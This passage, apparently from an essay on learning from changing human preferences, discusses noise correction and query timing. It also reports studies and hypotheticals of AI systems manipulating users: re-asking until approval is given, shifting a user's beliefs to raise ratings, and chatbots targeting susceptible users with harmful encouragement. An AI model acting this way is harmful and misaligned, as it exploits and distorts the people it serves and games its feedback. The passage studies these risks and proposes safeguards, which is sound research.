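A milder discount is a partial compromise. With γ at 0.8, the weighted answers correctly favour A for Ruth and B for Tara, but the model would have switched only after all three of Tara's new answers. Son and colleagues found that their method did as well as ordinary DPO when preferences had not changed, so a mild discount may do little harm with a large dataset. They simulated preference changes, for example by switching the model that labelled the data, so their tests don't show how well the method tracks changes in real people's preferences.

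The order of the answers helps indicate which correction to use. If Tara's three Bs had fallen at random among her ten answers, the chance of all three coming last would have been 1 in 120. With two Bs in five answers, the chance of both coming last would be 1 in 10, so that order would be weak evidence that she had changed. The order can't show why she changed, though.

Noise-robust fitting also requires an estimate of ε. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 5 to 20 per cent as the usual range. A retest estimates ε more directly, because two answers to the same question disagree with probability 2ε(1 − ε). Answers on difficult kidney pairs disagreed roughly 20 per cent of the time, which implies an ε of about 11 per cent. But disagreement on the obvious pairs was about 1 per cent or less, so using a single ε for all questions will correct some too much and others too little.

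The correction also makes estimates less precise. In Chowdhury and colleagues' analysis, the bound on the error grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε). Since that bound shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, keeping it the same takes about 2.8 times as many answers when ε is 0.2 and 25 times as many when ε is 0.4.

Newer methods try to respond only when someone has changed. *PEARL* (2026) is designed for cases where only some users' preferences change, although in its simulations the changed preferences settle after a short transition. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that an assistant needs feedback after it acts to keep up with changing preferences. If it updates after its first error following each change, the number of mistakes grows only with the number of changes. But the proof assumes that the feedback identifies the right action. If Ruth's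 answers are partly random, an assistant that switches after every error will do worse than one that sticks with her usual answer.

### When the system chooses the moment

Some AI systems choose which questions to ask. *EgoVeil*, which makes privacy decisions about video from wearable cameras, asks users to confirm the decisions it is least sure of. *EgoVeil* (2026) reports that these decisions included more errors than a random selection would. Asking about them is a good use of a few questions, but people's answers are also least stable when the choice is close, so the system should ask those questions more than once.

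A system that benefits from a particular answer could exploit the same instability by asking repeatedly. Suppose Ruth would approve a plan 20 per cent of the time, with each answer independent of the last. If the system asks up to five times and stops when she says yes, it has a 67 per cent chance of getting her approval. With up to ten attempts, the chance rises to 89 per cent, without the system persuading her of anything. Picking the right hour would probably help much less, because the average effects of time of day are so small, although a system that had learned Ruth's own habits might do better.

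Such a system could also change what Ruth wants. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model a person whose evaluation of an AI's actions depends on their current state, which the AI can affect. In their example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but he would if he became a conspiracy theorist. The first exposure scores −100 by his original preferences, and each later one scores +100 by his new ones. A system that adds up his ratings as he gives them gets a positive total after three steps, so it learns to convert him.

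Using only Bob's first answers doesn't solve the problem. If he was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it would work to keep him one. Retraining it regularly might not help either, because he would keep confirming the views it had maintained. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives, and all of them either encourage unwanted influence or make the system too cautious. One of the cautious ones permits a course of action only if every version of the person that could result prefers it to inaction, which in Bob's case would leave the system unable to do anything.

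There is some evidence that training chatbots on momentary approval can teach them to manipulate users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on feedback from users simulated by language models. The chatbots learned to encourage harmful behaviour, such as drug use, in users who rewarded it. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the chatbots learned to recognise and target them while treating the others normally. Because the users were simulated, the experiment doesn't show how often this would happen with real people.

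In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, looking for exchanges that could distort people's beliefs or lead them to hand over decisions that depend on their own values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Users who submitted feedback gave a thumbs-up more often than average to exchanges with moderate or severe potential for such harm. Some people later regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them, and one said "it wasn't me". The study doesn't show how many of those who approved at the time later felt regret.

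Developers sometimes check momentary reactions against later behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trains a chatbot on heart reactions, partly because they correlate with users returning. But users can return to a chatbot without endorsing its influence on them, for example to hear more conspiracy theories.

The simplest protection against strategic timing is to not let the system choose when to ask. Someone else would fix the dates and the number of questions in advance, as in a preregistered study, and count every answer, including refusals. For decisions that are hard to undo, the system would also need a second approval on another day.

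A fixed schedule doesn't prevent people from being influenced between sessions, and the questions themselves may change their preferences. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that asking people for their preferences helps to form them. Ten sessions about kidney patients could make Ruth care more about waiting lists. To detect this, researchers could randomly assign some people to answer only at the beginning and the end, and compare their final answers with those of people who attended every session. Randomly assigning people to sessions with or without the AI system would likewise show how far the system moves their preferences on average.
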